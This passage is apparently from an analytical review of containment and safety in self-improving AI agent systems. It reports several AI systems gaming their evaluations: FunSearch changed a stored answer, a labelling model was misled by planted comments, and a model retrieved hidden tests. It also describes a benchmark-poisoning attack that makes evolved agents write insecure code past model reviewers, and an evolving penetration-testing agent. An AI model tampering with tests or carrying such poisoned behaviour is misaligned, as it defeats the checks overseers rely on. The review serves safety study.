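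Shortcuts can also involve tampering with the scoring software. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, uses a language model to write programs for mathematical problems and scores the programs by running them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make the task easier. Isolation helps here only if it separates the candidate program from the scorer, as a trusted controller does.

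An archive helps a reviewer find every agent that inherited a bad change, but it doesn't make the code easier to understand, which is the problem it appears beside. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future search could reward agents for transparency, which would address that problem more directly.

The explanations stored with the code can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model started adding comments that listed skills the code didn't need, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The developers solved this by showing the second model the code without the comments. DGM's records also contain model-written explanations, such as the bug report behind each change, so it is safer for a reviewer to read the code first.

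Warnings help prevent carelessness but do little to prevent misuse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger coding agents could help people create harmful code, and they discourage "security-sensitive or unsandboxed deployment". A careful user may follow this advice, but someone who wants to write malware has no reason to. Keeping the code private would do more to prevent misuse, but it would also stop other researchers from checking the work. The team's judgment that the benefits of the research outweigh the risks is defensible, but the warning adds little support for it.

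### Safe to run, unsafe to use

A container that protects the host during the search doesn't make the selected agent safe to use afterwards. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, September 2026) demonstrates this with three of the systems discussed here. It examines what happens if a self-improving agent trains on a benchmark that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker can't touch the agent, its model or its container, but aims to make later versions of the agent write insecure code on ordinary, untampered tasks.

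The attack worked on SICA and Hyperagents with their original instructions. Roesner and Kohno ran five searches with tampered benchmarks on these systems, then gave an evolved agent from each search 10 ordinary tasks, three times each. All 30 solutions from each agent contained the security weakness. Agents from the matching searches with clean benchmarks never produced it.

DGM was harder to attack. The researchers had to change the prompt that DGM uses to choose its improvements, and even then the attack carried over to ordinary tasks with only one of the three models they tried. The original prompt was written to prevent overspecialization by directing DGM toward general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, so it probably protected against this attack by accident.

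Roesner and Kohno tested the candidates in Docker containers, but the attack didn't depend on escaping from them, because the insecure code caused harm only once someone used it elsewhere.

Review by language models didn't stop the attack either. SICA's committee of three model-based reviewers, which examines proposed changes, let the harmful ones through. In one run, the agent had pointed out that the new behavior was bad for security, but the committee only asked for simpler wording. When the researchers added a reviewer with explicit instructions to veto security problems, it approved the change in the first generation and objected in the second. This veto was a weak safeguard because a higher score could lead the reviewer to drop it.

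The weakness was also hard to remove. It survived further evolution on a clean benchmark in all three systems, and also on a general security benchmark. Only a benchmark designed with knowledge of the attack helped, and it removed the weakness completely only in Hyperagents. If someone noticed the problem, an archive like DGM's would let the operator go back to an ancestor from before the attack instead of trying to repair its descendants.

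These results are proofs of concept from a small number of searches. The tampered benchmarks also contained only tasks made for the attack, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect.

They advise developers to put security guidance into the self-improvement instructions and to test new agents on a trusted benchmark of their own as well as any outside one. They say reviewers should be able to block a change regardless of its score. They also recommend checking both the benchmarks and the finished agents with ordinary code analysis, and see a role for human supervision. Most of these measures concern what the search rewards and who can reject its results, which a sandbox doesn't determine.

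### Weak models, narrow tasks and no observed harm

The teams give three main reasons for thinking their precautions were sufficient: the models were too weak to do serious harm, the tasks were narrow, and nobody observed any harm. This argument is reasonable for the original experiments, since DGM's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, were very unlikely to break out of a container.

However, using a weak model reduces only the risk of harms that require skill. A weak model probably won't find an unknown flaw in the host's kernel, but it may well delete the wrong folder, the kind of accident the ADAS team warned about. *The AI Scientist* used models of about the same generation as DGM's, including a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the incidents it reports took much skill, though the paper doesn't attribute them to particular models.

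Narrow tasks don't restrict what an agent's code can do on the computer. One set of experiments in *The AI Scientist* trained tiny image-generation models on simple two-dimensional shapes. FunSearch worked on a single mathematical problem at a time and still tampered with the stored answer.

The third claim, that nobody observed any harm, depends on how closely people looked and which model they were watching. Roesner and Kohno found a flaw in how both DGM and Hyperagents set up the container for certain programming tasks. The hidden tests and the reference solution were still in the project's version history, where an agent could retrieve them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in early trials. The Hyperagents team confirmed the flaw and the proposed fix.

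The models in the original experiments may never have exploited this flaw. If so, that reflected their own habits or limits and was not evidence that the container hid the answers. The same software behaved differently when a newer model ran inside it.

Dharna and colleagues report a similar surprise with NetHack, a dungeon exploration computer game. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. An agent trained with a new method succeeded 40% of the time, but it had learned to stay on the first level and eat a hallucinogenic monster, after which other monsters sometimes looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this trick in the same test. A test can therefore have a loophole even if several weaker systems never exploited it.

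Models have changed a great deal since DGM's search, and DGM's own results showed how much a new model can matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The initial agent scored about the same with either model, so its results would not have suggested this gain.

By September 2026, Roesner and Kohno were describing Claude 3.5 Sonnet as deprecated and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a leading model of late 2025, and the Infinity Machine was running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models instructed to attack had also broken into real organizations from the mistakenly connected test environments, so it is hard to keep assuming that a model lacks the skill.

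A newer model isn't always riskier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the tampered benchmark in the modified DGM but not in SICA or Hyperagents. The risk depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so a new scaffold also needs a new safety assessment.

### Agents that evolve to attack

One would expect the strongest containment where agents practice breaking into computers. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves an agent while it attacks a particular target. After a failed attempt, a language model diagnoses what went wrong and revises the agent's strategy, rules for using the command line, skill library and method of reading output. The search tries up to 16 agents per target.

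The targets come from hacking competitions, simulated penetration tests and a benchmark of vulnerabilities in real software. On the penetration tests, the open model Kimi-K2.5 solved 60.6% of the scenarios in 16 attempts with the initial agent, and 72.7% when the agent could evolve. The benchmark of real vulnerabilities has 40 tasks, which the researchers ran in two settings with four models. That allows for as many as

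$$40 \times 2 \times 16 \times 4 = 5{,}120 \text{ attempted attacks}$$

on this benchmark alone.

Fan and colleagues report that they evaluated the system only on controlled benchmarks and ran the agent's commands in a "non-interactive sandbox". A model proposes edits to the agent, and a filter skips any that touch the scoring code or use a file path that could lead outside the agent's own directory. The system also discards edits that fail a syntax check or prevent the agent from starting.

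The filter is a sensible protection for the scores, but it applies to edits, and most of the danger comes from the commands that the finished agent runs. That danger depends mainly on the kind of sandbox and on which machines the agent can reach. "Non-interactive" only means that a command can't stop to wait for input. An attacking agent has to connect to its target, so the network rules must let it reach only that target and its model. The main text doesn't describe such rules. A reader would look for them in the appendices, which also cover the devices and the evaluation software.

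Two design choices made for reasons unrelated to containment also limit the risk. Each search starts from the same simple agent and lasts only a few generations, so dangerous behavior has little time to build up and doesn't carry over to the next target. Fan and colleagues also write the agent's skills as readable instructions instead of ready-made attack programs to make failures easier to diagnose, which also makes the skills easier for a human reviewer to check.

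These measures are roughly comparable to those of the coding studies, and the isolation is described in less detail than for the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose agents only wrote ordinary software. The two kinds of work also differ little in practice. When Fan and colleagues ran HGM, the self-improving coding agent, on the same real-world vulnerabilities for comparison, it solved 10 of the 40 tasks across its whole search. A team that relies on its narrow coding benchmarks as a safeguard can't expect other users to limit the agent to those benchmarks.

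Fan and colleagues recognize that their system, CyberEvolver, could make unauthorized attacks easier. They call for controlled benchmarks, responsible release and explicit boundaries on who may attack what, and they are releasing the system along with their evaluation software. The researchers who built the experimental computer worm went further. Their host enforced limits, and the agent needed a permit to start. A similar permit for CyberEvolver, tied to a list of authorized targets and checked outside the agent, would enforce the boundary that its developers only recommend.
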